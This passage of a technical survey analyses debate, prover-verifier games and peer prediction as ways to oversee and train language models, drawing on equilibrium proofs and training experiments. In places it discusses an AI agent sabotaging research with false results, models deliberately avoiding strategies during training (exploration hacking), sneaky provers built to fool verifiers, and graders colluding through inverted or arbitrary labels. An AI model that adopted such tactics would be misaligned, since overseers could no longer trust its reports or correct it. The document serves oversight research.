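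Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are this fragile. It rejects both, which makes it less useful but doesn't let the liar win. In their example, a model that submits a large change to a program would need to supply enough overlapping tests that the code still looks sound even if any one test is in doubt. More generally, they look to claims supported by many independent pieces of evidence, but warn that asking the judge about each piece isn't enough to establish that the pieces are independent.

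In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the formal work but objected that it leaves the hardest part unsolved. She said it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always reject every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes had wanted a way to reject those arguments while still accepting honest ones that are long and fragile.

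The July 2026 correction changed the definition of stability to limit the effect of small errors in Bob's overall probabilities. The original definition limited the effect of small errors in his conditional probabilities, meaning his probability for a subclaim given how the earlier ones came out. If all ten subclaims are true and Bob doubts them in the way described above, his overall probability for each is off by only 0.1, but his conditional probability for the tenth is off by 1 whenever the first nine come out true. The original definition didn't limit the effect of an error that large, so it didn't rule out an estimator who coordinates many small doubts to deny a true claim.

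### What every equilibrium guarantees

The theorem combines two results. The first, completeness, concerns an honest prover. If Alice can answer every subclaim in a ρ-stable argument, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is. The second, soundness, concerns any prover. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some estimator with moderately more computing power can hold her average payoff to

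(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that shrinks as Bob uses more computation.

Now suppose Alice is wrong on a share γ of questions in an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of α. Honesty would earn her at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), where the 2ε allows for a few questions on which the honest argument fails. Her actual payoff must come within α of this. Bob's best reply must also hold her close to the limit set by soundness, so

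(1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) − α ≤ (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η + α.

If η is ε/ρ^(d+1) and α is smaller than that, γ must be below 5ε. In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads, Alice's answer is therefore right with probability above 1 − 5ε. Three conditions have to hold:

- Some strategy open to Alice answers the question and all the subclaims in the argument correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this provability.
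- The argument is ρ-stable.
- The tolerance α is below ε/ρ^(d+1).

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.02, the theorem guarantees 90 percent accuracy. But training must solve the game to within 0.02/256, or about 0.00008, although a single bet on the judge's verdict can gain or lose nearly a full point. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1, a developer would need about 1.6 million debates to measure the average that precisely. Provability and stability must also hold on nearly all questions. If an honest Alice lost a full point with each failure, failures on about one question in 6,400 would use up the allowance, which is twice this tolerance. With ten rounds instead of three, the tolerance falls to about 5 billionths.

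The prover, Alice, has to move first because the proof constructs the estimator, Bob, as a reply to her particular strategy. An honest Alice doesn't need to know anything about Bob, since her strategy works against every estimator. The construction starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. It then searches for any bet of Alice's that would make money on average, adjusts Bob's probabilities to remove the profit, and repeats. Bob ends up with probabilities that may be wrong but that Alice can't tell apart from the truth.

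The same inequalities apply to an approximate Nash equilibrium, as long as Alice plays one fixed strategy, because they require only that neither player can gain more than α by switching. If she randomizes among many strategies, Bob needs a reply that works against the whole mixture, and the proof doesn't show that an efficient one exists.

Even against a fixed Alice, the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody could use the proof's method to build him, because each adjustment requires the true answers. His size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round and in proportion to 1/η², which is about 160 million in the worked case. Training would have to find such an estimator by other means. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always learns against something close to Bob's best reply.

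### Reading success from the prover's payoff

The prover's average payoff at equilibrium depends on its accuracy, unlike the win rate in ordinary debate. In the worked case, Alice's accuracy is at least 256 times her average payoff, minus about 0.04 to account for η and α. A payoff of 0.0037 implies at least 91 percent accuracy. A payoff of 0.002 guarantees only 47 percent, so either training has failed or Alice cannot produce stable arguments for many of the questions.

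This works only if Bob is close to his best reply. If he believed everything Alice says, she could give false answers, collect the first payment of 1/256 each time and bet "about right" from then on. She would then get the same payoff as a perfectly honest prover. A developer could check for this by holding Alice fixed and training Bob further. If her payoff falls, it was previously too high to be a reliable measure of her accuracy. If it doesn't fall, Bob may already be playing well, or the extra training may have failed to find a better reply.

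### A version with a fixed reply

Li and colleagues, including four of the corrected paper's six authors, published a new protocol in October 2026 in which Bob no longer needs a reply tailored to Alice. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is, and Alice loses at once if the fragility exceeds the limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The judge checks the last subclaim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

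In the published-papers example, Bob picks one of the papers that Alice counts as support. If her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of them. Each round therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading from one false claim to another, so she loses a d-round debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1 in 64, and 200 repetitions would catch a false answer about 96 percent of the time. If each claim rested on 99 papers or other subclaims, checking everything three rounds deep would instead mean checking about 970,000 items.

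Honesty is now a dominant strategy: it serves each player well whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, and Bob's random checks work against every dishonest Alice. Since the game is zero-sum, Alice must win with certainty in every Nash equilibrium, because she could do so by being honest. Her answer must also be true, because Bob could switch to random checks and sometimes beat a false one. This result holds for each individual question, while the earlier theorem holds only on average over many questions.

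It also allows a larger tolerance. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Alice's error rate in an approximate equilibrium is at most 128α in the worked case, so 90 percent accuracy requires α to be below about 0.0008. The protocol still rejects fragile arguments. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can only question the judge, without access to how the judge reaches a verdict, needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find the flaw.

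They expect models to reach a dominant-strategy equilibrium more easily in training, but their proofs concern only the game. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study the learning itself in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, debaters face a series of questions without knowing the judge's standards in advance, and they see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases competing debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make only a fixed number of mistakes. So competition may prevent debaters from learning to play the right equilibrium even when the game has one.

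### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how a developer might use an equilibrium guarantee. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

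1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The theorem about prover-estimator debate would support the second claim, which requires a guarantee for every approximate equilibrium. The first claim has much weaker support. If rewards have stopped rising, a developer can conclude at most that training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer increase reward. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying some well-rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They call this view "mostly a hunch" and say nobody yet knows how to guarantee that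 a model has explored enough.

The second claim also needs more than the theorem. The questions must have stable arguments for the system to be useful, and the judge must be free of serious systematic errors. If the judge is biased, even an honest Bob can lose. If he predicts the judge's verdicts, those verdicts may contradict one another, and Alice can win the consistency bets. If he stays consistent, he loses when the judge decides.

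Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the judge to cancel out during training, but Lechner and colleagues find that errors in unfavorable places can do lasting damage. For any constant m above 1, they construct a problem that a learner can learn with m mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, every learner makes at least on the order of m times k mistakes.

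The fourth claim depends on where the agent works. Buhl and colleagues put it in a data center with no outside connection, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, extract a research paper and reset everything. They assume each remaining error does as much harm as possible and argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows. At the 10 percent error rate from the worked case, a run of 1,000 actions could include about 100 bad ones, so the developer would have to show that 100 well-chosen actions couldn't produce a convincing false paper. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

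### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with the protocol, using questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test whose passages often run to several thousand words. In the main experiment, the prover and the estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger commercial models acted as the judge and decided the final subclaims by majority vote.

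Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned in every iteration from a score that penalizes the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict. The prover learned every fifth iteration through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior.

Neither model improved much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 without a clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far its behavior had moved from the starting model stayed almost flat. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Their estimates were unstable, and prover rewards were near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent throughout.

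The simplest explanation for the results is that the models didn't learn. The prover had at most 20 updates in the main experiment and barely changed, so its final behavior mainly reflects where it started. Guan and Hou come close to saying this in their discussion, where they write that their setup "fails to learn even in non-adversarial settings". Their abstract instead says that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses or collapse into non-informative equilibria", but the results don't support either description. A prover that exploited the estimator would earn positive rewards, and this one mostly lost. Guan and Hou also didn't check for an equilibrium by training one model against a fixed copy of the other.

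Models this small may have had no better strategy available, in which case they would have been in a local equilibrium from the start. But the estimator had access to the passage and still gave probabilities near 50 percent, which suggests that a model with better reading comprehension could have scored higher.

The experiment also doesn't test the theorem. The estimator's reward depended on its accuracy instead of the prover's losses, and the prover's reward encouraged correct final answers, so the game was no longer zero-sum. The subclaims didn't form stable arguments, and the prover often couldn't produce a coherent breakdown, let alone answer every part of it. Guan and Hou also kept the debates short and didn't test for obfuscated arguments. They propose first training the estimator on a cleaned set of subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, then holding it fixed while the prover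 learns. This would show whether the prover can learn from the reward at all before both models have to adapt to each other.

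## Prover-verifier training and the order of moves

In a prover-verifier game, one model argues for an answer and a weaker model decides whether to believe it. Anil and colleagues introduced the design in 2021 for cases where the developer trusts the verifier but not the prover. The verifier earns reward for correct decisions. The prover always argues for "yes", and its reward rises with the probability the verifier assigns to "yes", even when the correct answer is "no".

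Suppose the question is whether a large number is composite, meaning it is the product of two smaller numbers. Half of the training numbers are composite and half are prime, and the verifier can multiply but can't factor. If the number is composite, the prover can send two factors, which the verifier checks by multiplying them. If the number is prime, the prover has no factors to send and can only send an empty message.

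A verifier that accepts only correct factors has two properties:

- Completeness: if the answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, no prover can convince the verifier.

Soundness holds against every possible prover, so it is stronger than a low error rate against the prover used in training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses this distinction to sort earlier guarantees into those that hold against every prover and those that only limit average error over a set of tasks.

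### Eight orders of play

Prover-verifier games can differ in when the prover and the verifier each commit to a strategy and when the question is revealed. Anil and colleagues compare the eight possible orders of these events and examine how the equilibria of each relate to the complete and sound protocols.

| Order | Every sound protocol is an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is sound | Failure |
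|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both models together, question | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, both models together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
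| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The first two orders fully implement the intended behavior, and the third only partially implements it.

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the question. If the question is whether 91 is composite, a verifier that always says yes gets full reward, because 91 is 7 × 13. It would also accept 97, which is prime. A network that memorizes the answers to a few labeled training questions has much the same defect.

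The coordination problem arises when both models commit to their strategies at the same time. Suppose the prover always sends an empty message, and the verifier always gives "yes" a probability of 50 percent. Neither model gains by changing its strategy alone, because the verifier would ignore any factors the prover sent, and the prover sends none for the verifier to trust. This is an uninformative equilibrium like those in the matching game.

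A verifier that commits first can avoid the unintended equilibrium by announcing that it will accept only correct factors, which gives the prover a reason to send them. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the equilibrium payoffs of a leader, the player that commits first, are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the same game.

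Flood-the-zone occurs when the prover commits first and the verifier adapts to it. The prover's loss on each question is −log₂ v, where v is the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If the prover commits to sending factors for a fraction a of the composite numbers, the verifier learns that factors always mean "yes" and that an empty message means "yes" with probability (1 − a)/(2 − a).

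| Share of composites with factors | Verifier's "yes" after an empty message | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0% | infinite |

Sending factors makes the prover's empty messages more suspicious, and the prover loses more from this than it gains, so its best commitment is never to send factors. This result depends on the logarithm in the prover's reward. If the reward were v, its average would be one half for every a, because a verifier with accurate probabilities assigns "yes" an average probability of one half, so the prover would be indifferent about how much to reveal. In prover-estimator debate, the prover also moves first, but it chooses which answer to defend.

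### Why committing first works

The proof assumes that the verifier has at least one complete and sound strategy. If the verifier commits to that strategy, the prover's best reply is to prove every true claim, and the prover can't win on false ones, so the verifier makes no errors. A verifier that moves first can always choose this strategy, so it makes no errors in any equilibrium.

Suppose the verifier's strategy in some equilibrium isn't complete. Then there is a true claim that no prover can fully convince the verifier of, so the verifier errs on that claim. If the strategy isn't sound, some message makes the verifier assign a positive probability to a false claim. The prover moves second and would send that message or a more effective one, so the verifier errs on the false claim. Both cases contradict the first step, so the verifier's strategy is complete and sound in every equilibrium.

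The prover has to choose its best message separately for each question. If it minimized only its average loss, a verifier that gave prime numbers a probability of exactly zero would make that average infinite whatever the prover did, so sending factors for composite numbers would not lower it. Keeping the verifier's probabilities slightly above zero avoids this.

The second half of the proof requires only that the prover plays its best reply, so it holds regardless of who moves first. A Nash equilibrium in which the verifier makes no errors is therefore also complete and sound, and in every bad Nash equilibrium the verifier makes visible mistakes. For example, the verifier that ignores the prover is right only half the time.

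To use this, a developer needs questions with known answers and a prover that has found its best reply. Otherwise, high accuracy can be misleading. Anil and colleagues warn that the verifier may rely on a "tell", a quirk in the prover's messages that happens to accompany false claims. They test for this by freezing the verifier and either training the prover further or searching directly for messages that the verifier accepts.

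### What gradient training does

Anil and colleagues analyze training on a problem they call the binary erasure channel. The prover sees a 0 or a 1, and the verifier has to guess which from the prover's message alone. The prover can send the token "1" only if the input is 1 and the token "0" only if it is 0, but it can send one of several blank tokens whatever the input. The token "1" therefore proves that the input is 1, just as a number's factors prove that it is composite.

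When both models use ordinary gradient descent, they reach the sound protocol from any starting point at which the prover has some chance of sending each available token. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

The composite numbers show why this works. A prover that sometimes sends factors teaches the verifier to trust them. If the prover treats the verifier's current behavior as fixed, factors earn more reward than an empty message, so it sends them more often. The verifier then trusts empty messages less, which pushes the prover to send factors even more often. Each step improves the prover's reward against the current verifier, but the prover ends up with a lower reward than if it had never sent factors.

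Anil and colleagues prove that if the prover anticipates the verifier's reaction, its training converges to sending only blank tokens. The good result for ordinary gradient descent thus depends on the prover not foreseeing how its messages will change the verifier. For the orders in which the verifier commits first, they prove only local convergence, meaning that training reaches the equilibrium if it starts close enough.

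They also trained small networks on images that each contain a red or blue plus sign. The verifier could examine only part of an image, and the prover, which always argued for blue, told it where to look. The prover learned to send the location of a blue plus if there was one, and otherwise that of the most convincing patch. Against a frozen verifier, training the prover further produced no false acceptances, and optimizing the messages directly succeeded about 1 percent of the time. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim under both attacks. These figures come from the best of four training runs, at the point where the verifier performed best.

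### Solutions that people can check

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapted the game to language models. The prover writes solutions to grade-school math problems, and the verifier scores them. One model plays both a helpful prover, which earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover, which earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

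In their theorem, the verifier again commits first. In every equilibrium, the helpful prover is always correct and fully convincing, and the verifier rejects all incorrect solutions. The reward must rank any solution that fits the prover's role above any that doesn't, and must otherwise rise with the verifier's score. The proof also assumes that the prover can produce any solution and that the verifier can achieve perfect accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models don't match the theory exactly and that training isn't guaranteed to find such an equilibrium efficiently.

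A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so a verifier that could solve the problems could compare only the answers and accept gibberish that ended with the right number. The theorem alone therefore doesn't make solutions readable; the verifier must also be too weak to solve the problems unaided. In the experiments, a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this is also because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, but it worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth.

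Training alternated between two phases:

1. A fresh verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover, also restarted from its original state, learned by reinforcement learning to convince this verifier in both roles.

The reward that met the theorem's conditions worked worse than one that violated them. With the first reward, the helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different styles, so a verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. The more successful reward gave a flat penalty to every solution with a below-average score, even if the solution fit the prover's role, which pushed both provers to prioritize being convincing. By the last round, a tiny classifier could no longer tell the provers apart.

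Kirchner and colleagues then trained new sneaky provers against frozen verifiers. After the initial round, none of three attacks defeated verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Two of the attacks continued to defeat verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until round 4.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues also had 75 people judge solutions in up to 45 seconds each, and collected about 16,000 judgments. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers as on those from the less optimized model. After prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, but the prover achieved only half of the accuracy gain that came from training only for correct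 answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the prover's work between two models to avoid the legibility tax. A solver trains only to get correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argues for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

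Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria in which the verifier commits first are exactly those with a complete and sound verifier and a faithful translator. In these equilibria, if the solver is wrong, the translator still presents the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it. In the theorem, the faithful translator always gains by being more convincing, but they trained with a different reward, which penalizes it for scoring well above average when the solver is wrong.

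They trained 7-billion-parameter solvers and translators with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. But a translator that copied the solver's text would do equally well, so the accuracy figures don't show that the solutions became easier to check. There is limited evidence that they did. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's solutions looked shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people. They also note that the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

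### Verifiers that sometimes err

These theorems require a verifier that never accepts a false claim. Given a single message, such a verifier can handle only problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs. A verifier that can ask questions over several rounds and tolerate a small chance of error can in principle check everything in PSPACE, the class that debate also covers.

Hammond and Adam-Day argue that the link between equilibria and proofs no longer holds once verifiers can randomize and err. One reason is that the verifier is rewarded for its average accuracy. Suppose a quick check is right 99 percent of the time on most questions, but one question in a thousand contains a kind of false claim that it almost always accepts. A slower check is right 70 percent of the time on every question. Repeating the slower check and taking the majority result can make errors rare on every question,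 provided the errors are independent. Repeating the quick check doesn't help with the false claims it almost always accepts. The quick check still has the higher average accuracy, so the verifier would commit to it.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore score the models by their worst-case error rates. Let c be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and s its highest error rate on any false claim. The verifier minimizes c + s, and the prover minimizes c − s. A protocol counts as a valid proof system if c + s is below 1, because the verifier then accepts every true claim more often than any false one. Repetition can widen this difference. They prove that a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits first. They set the tolerance wide enough to include every protocol with c + s below 1.

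Training on the worst question is difficult because a finite set of examples may not include it. Hammond and Adam-Day propose methods for this but didn't use them in their experiments. In one experiment, GPT-4o tried to persuade the smaller GPT-4o-mini that programs met their specifications, when half of the programs contained a subtle bug. The best protocols improved accuracy by about 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. The lone verifiers rejected programs too often because they learned only from their own correct guesses. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some guesses with the true label, the lone verifier became much more accurate while the protocols' accuracy changed little, so poor training had probably exaggerated the original gap.

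Verifiers that stay fixed have similar limits. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which uses fixed language models as verifiers, points out that they may reject good arguments or miss flaws when a subject is near the limit of their competence.

### Whether alternating rounds make the verifier a leader

In training, neither model commits first, since both keep changing. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023) describes two ways to approximate having a leader. The follower can finish adapting before each of the leader's steps, or it can learn much faster than the leader. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) reports that training can move away from some Stackelberg equilibria if both models learn at the same speed.

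A difference in learning speed isn't enough to make one player the leader, though. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the leader's updates also account for how the follower will react. Hammond and Adam-Day give the corresponding update for a verifier, but computing the correction for the prover's reaction is impractical for large networks.

The experiments depart from this scheme. On the binary erasure channel, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for each update to the prover, the reverse of what a leading verifier requires. They sought a Nash equilibrium and then used the frozen-verifier tests to check whether it was also an equilibrium with the verifier leading. Kirchner and colleagues let the prover adapt to a fixed verifier in each round, but they trained that verifier on past provers, without anticipating the next one. *Cross-Agent Learning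 Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) replaces the sneaky prover with evidence corrupted by noise, which doesn't adapt to the verifier's weaknesses.

The missing correction may matter less than it seems. On each question in Anil and colleagues' game, the prover maximizes the probability of "yes", and the verifier's loss depends only on that probability. At the prover's best message, small changes to the message don't affect the probability, so the correction is zero. A developer could therefore train the prover fully, change the verifier slightly and repeat. This shortcut fails if the prover can't optimize each question separately, for instance because its network is too small or training penalizes it for departing from its original behavior.

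Even a verifier that leads in this way can get stuck if it takes only small steps. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 50 percent after an empty message and 30 percent after correct factors, because it has never learned how to interpret factors. The prover therefore sends empty messages. Raising the 30 percent to 31 changes nothing, because the prover won't switch to sending factors until that probability exceeds 50 percent. This is a local equilibrium even with the verifier leading, and the theorems rule out such equilibria only when they are global. Getting stuck is less likely if the prover starts out sending informative messages. Anil and colleagues found that first training the prover to solve the task helped on the image problem, and Kirchner and colleagues started with a prover that already wrote readable solutions.

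If training doesn't make the verifier a leader, only the weaker guarantee in the third row of the table of orders holds, which is that the sound protocol is one of several equilibria. A developer can still test the finished verifier by freezing it and training new provers against it. If it makes no errors against a prover's true best reply, it is complete and sound on the questions tested, however it was trained. But if the new provers cause no errors, that may be only because training didn't find their best replies. Kirchner and colleagues also define soundness only against provers of the same kind as the helpful one, so a developer who later pairs the verifier with a stronger prover would have to repeat the tests.

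## Rewarding models for agreeing with one another

Prover-verifier training needs some questions with known answers, so that the program can reward the verifier for being right. Peer prediction can work without known answers because it rewards a report according to how well it predicts someone else's report about the same thing. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed the method for ratings of products, papers and grant proposals, where there may be no objective result to compare a rating with.

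In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A rater has a good experience with probability 85 percent if the product is good and 45 percent if it is bad. A rater who has a bad experience should still think there is a 54 percent chance that the next rater will have a good one. If the program rewards raters for matching the next rating, this rater does best by falsely reporting a good experience.

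Peer prediction instead turns each rating into a forecast of the next one. After a "bad" report, the program calculates a 54 percent chance that the next report will be "good". After a "good" report, it calculates 71 percent. It then pays the rater the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next rater's report. Under this rule, the most accurate forecast earns the most on average. After a bad experience, a rater earns an average of 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69 by reporting honestly, and 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75 by reporting "good".

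Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but the calculation assumes the next rater is honest. If all raters always say "good", each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, and a rater who switches to "bad" scores −0.62. This is also an equilibrium, and its score is higher than the honest average of −0.63. Always saying "bad" is a third equilibrium, with a score of −0.77. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude to get higher scores. The program also needs figures for how common good products are and how often good and bad products please a rater, which the researchers suggest estimating from past ratings.

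### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Suppose two models grade answers, half of which are good. Each judges 80 percent of them correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If both report honestly, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both always report "good", they agree every time, so a reward for agreement favors constant reports over honest ones. In the matching game, both kinds of report earned the same reward because both models saw the true state without error.

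*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) corrects for this by comparing reports across questions. In the simplest version, two graders get 1 point if they agree on a question they both graded. The program then compares one other report from each grader, on two different questions, and subtracts 1 point if those match. Graders who always say "good" gain a point and lose a point, so they earn 0. Honest graders match 68 percent of the time on a shared question but only 50 percent of the time on different questions, so they earn 0.18 points on average.

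| One grader's strategy | Other is honest | Other inverts | Other always says "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Inverts | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Always says "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction gives honest reports a higher reward than constant reports, but two graders who both invert their judgments still receive 0.18. Dasgupta and Ghosh mention this equilibrium in a footnote and call it unnatural, risky and unlikely to arise in practice.

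Let x be the probability that a grader says "good" after judging an answer good, minus the probability that it says "good" after judging an answer bad. An honest grader has x = 1, one that inverts its judgments has x = −1, and one that ignores them has x = 0. Two graders with values x₁ and x₂ earn an average reward of 0.18·x₁·x₂. During training, this reward would push each grader toward honesty if the other leans even slightly that way, and toward inversion if the other leans toward inversion.

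Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium gives any grader a higher reward than honesty does, as long as the graders treat all questions alike. They do not prove that honesty is the only equilibrium. If both graders always say "good", neither gains by being the first to report honestly. If judging also reduces a grader's reward, for example through a penalty for long reasoning, the first to try it ends up worse off. If both graders report the opposite of what they judge, they have no reason to change even if they could switch together, because honesty would give them the same reward.

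A few trusted graders can remove the constant equilibria. Suppose 5 percent of a grader's comparisons are with a trusted grader who is honest and equally accurate, and the rest are with graders who always say "good". Honest grading then earns 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 per question, and the developer can scale up all the rewards until this outweighs the effort of judging. The program can compute the rewards without identifying the trusted graders. But if the other 95 percent invert their grades, inverting earns 0.18 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.162 and honesty loses the same amount. To eliminate this equilibrium, more than half of the comparisons would have to be with trusted graders.

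A developer could detect inversion by checking a few answers, but this is harder if the graders invert only in some subjects. If each subject has equal numbers of good and bad answers, every such pattern earns the graders a reward of 0.18 when they share it, so the developer would need to check some answers in every subject.

The theorem also assumes that graders can coordinate only on their judgments of quality. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, mention a well-known problem in which graders base their reports on something irrelevant, such as the first word of an essay. Suppose both models say "good" whenever an answer has an even number of words. They always match on the same answer and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honest grading. Two language models that read the same text have many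 such features to choose from.

### Measuring the information in reports

Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction covers questions with two possible answers. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck developed a more general approach, which rewards the mutual information between two reports. Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one report helps predict the other. It is about 0.1 bits for the two honest graders' reports and zero for reports that never vary.

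A model can't raise its score on this measure by altering its judgment before reporting it. If it discards part of its judgment or adds noise, its report contains no more information about what the other model saw than before, so its score falls or stays the same. This holds for any number of possible answers and every way of garbling them.

However, swapping labels loses no information. With four possible answers, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the labels, only one of which is honest. If two models use the same assignment, any score that depends only on mutual information will be the same as if both were honest.

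*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this kind. One language model generates answers, and several others, the discriminators, label each answer correct or incorrect. The score comes from Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). For each pair of discriminators, the program divides the questions into two groups and makes a table for each group that counts each combination of labels. The determinant of a table is the number of answers both label correct times the number both label incorrect, minus the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The reward is the product of the two groups' determinants.

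Using probabilities instead of counts, the determinant for the two graders described above is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09 if both are honest and 0 if either always gives the same answer. Chen and colleagues state that honesty is a dominant strategy, but their proof makes an exception for relabeling. If one discriminator inverts its labels, both determinants change sign, so their product stays the same.

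This makes the score weaker than Dasgupta and Ghosh's in one respect, because a lone inverter among honest graders loses points under their rule but not under this one. With three discriminators, all eight combinations of honest and inverting models are equilibria with the same rewards. Every model giving constant labels is also an equilibrium, since every determinant is then zero and no single model can change that.

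Chen and colleagues also prove that the discriminators' behavior converges to a truthful equilibrium, but they assume that it starts and stays near truthful labeling. The proof therefore doesn't cover what happens near the other equilibria.

In their experiments, three discriminators, each with about 7 billion parameters, adjusted their label probabilities over ten iterations without changing the networks themselves. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, the majority answer was right 87.0 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the figures were 70.7 and 60.0 percent. Part of this gain came from weaker models catching up with a stronger one. On ARC-Challenge, the best discriminator had scored 82.9 percent on its own, while the other two rose from under 60 percent to about 86. On GPQA, a much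 harder test with four options per question, the majority answer was right only 22.5 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

### Judgments that are finer than labels

A model that reads an essay gets much more information than a two-way label can express, so even an honest grader has to decide where "good" begins. Frongillo and colleagues study graders who each see a number and report "high" if it exceeds some threshold. They then examine how the threshold gradually moves as graders near it switch to whichever report earns them a higher reward.

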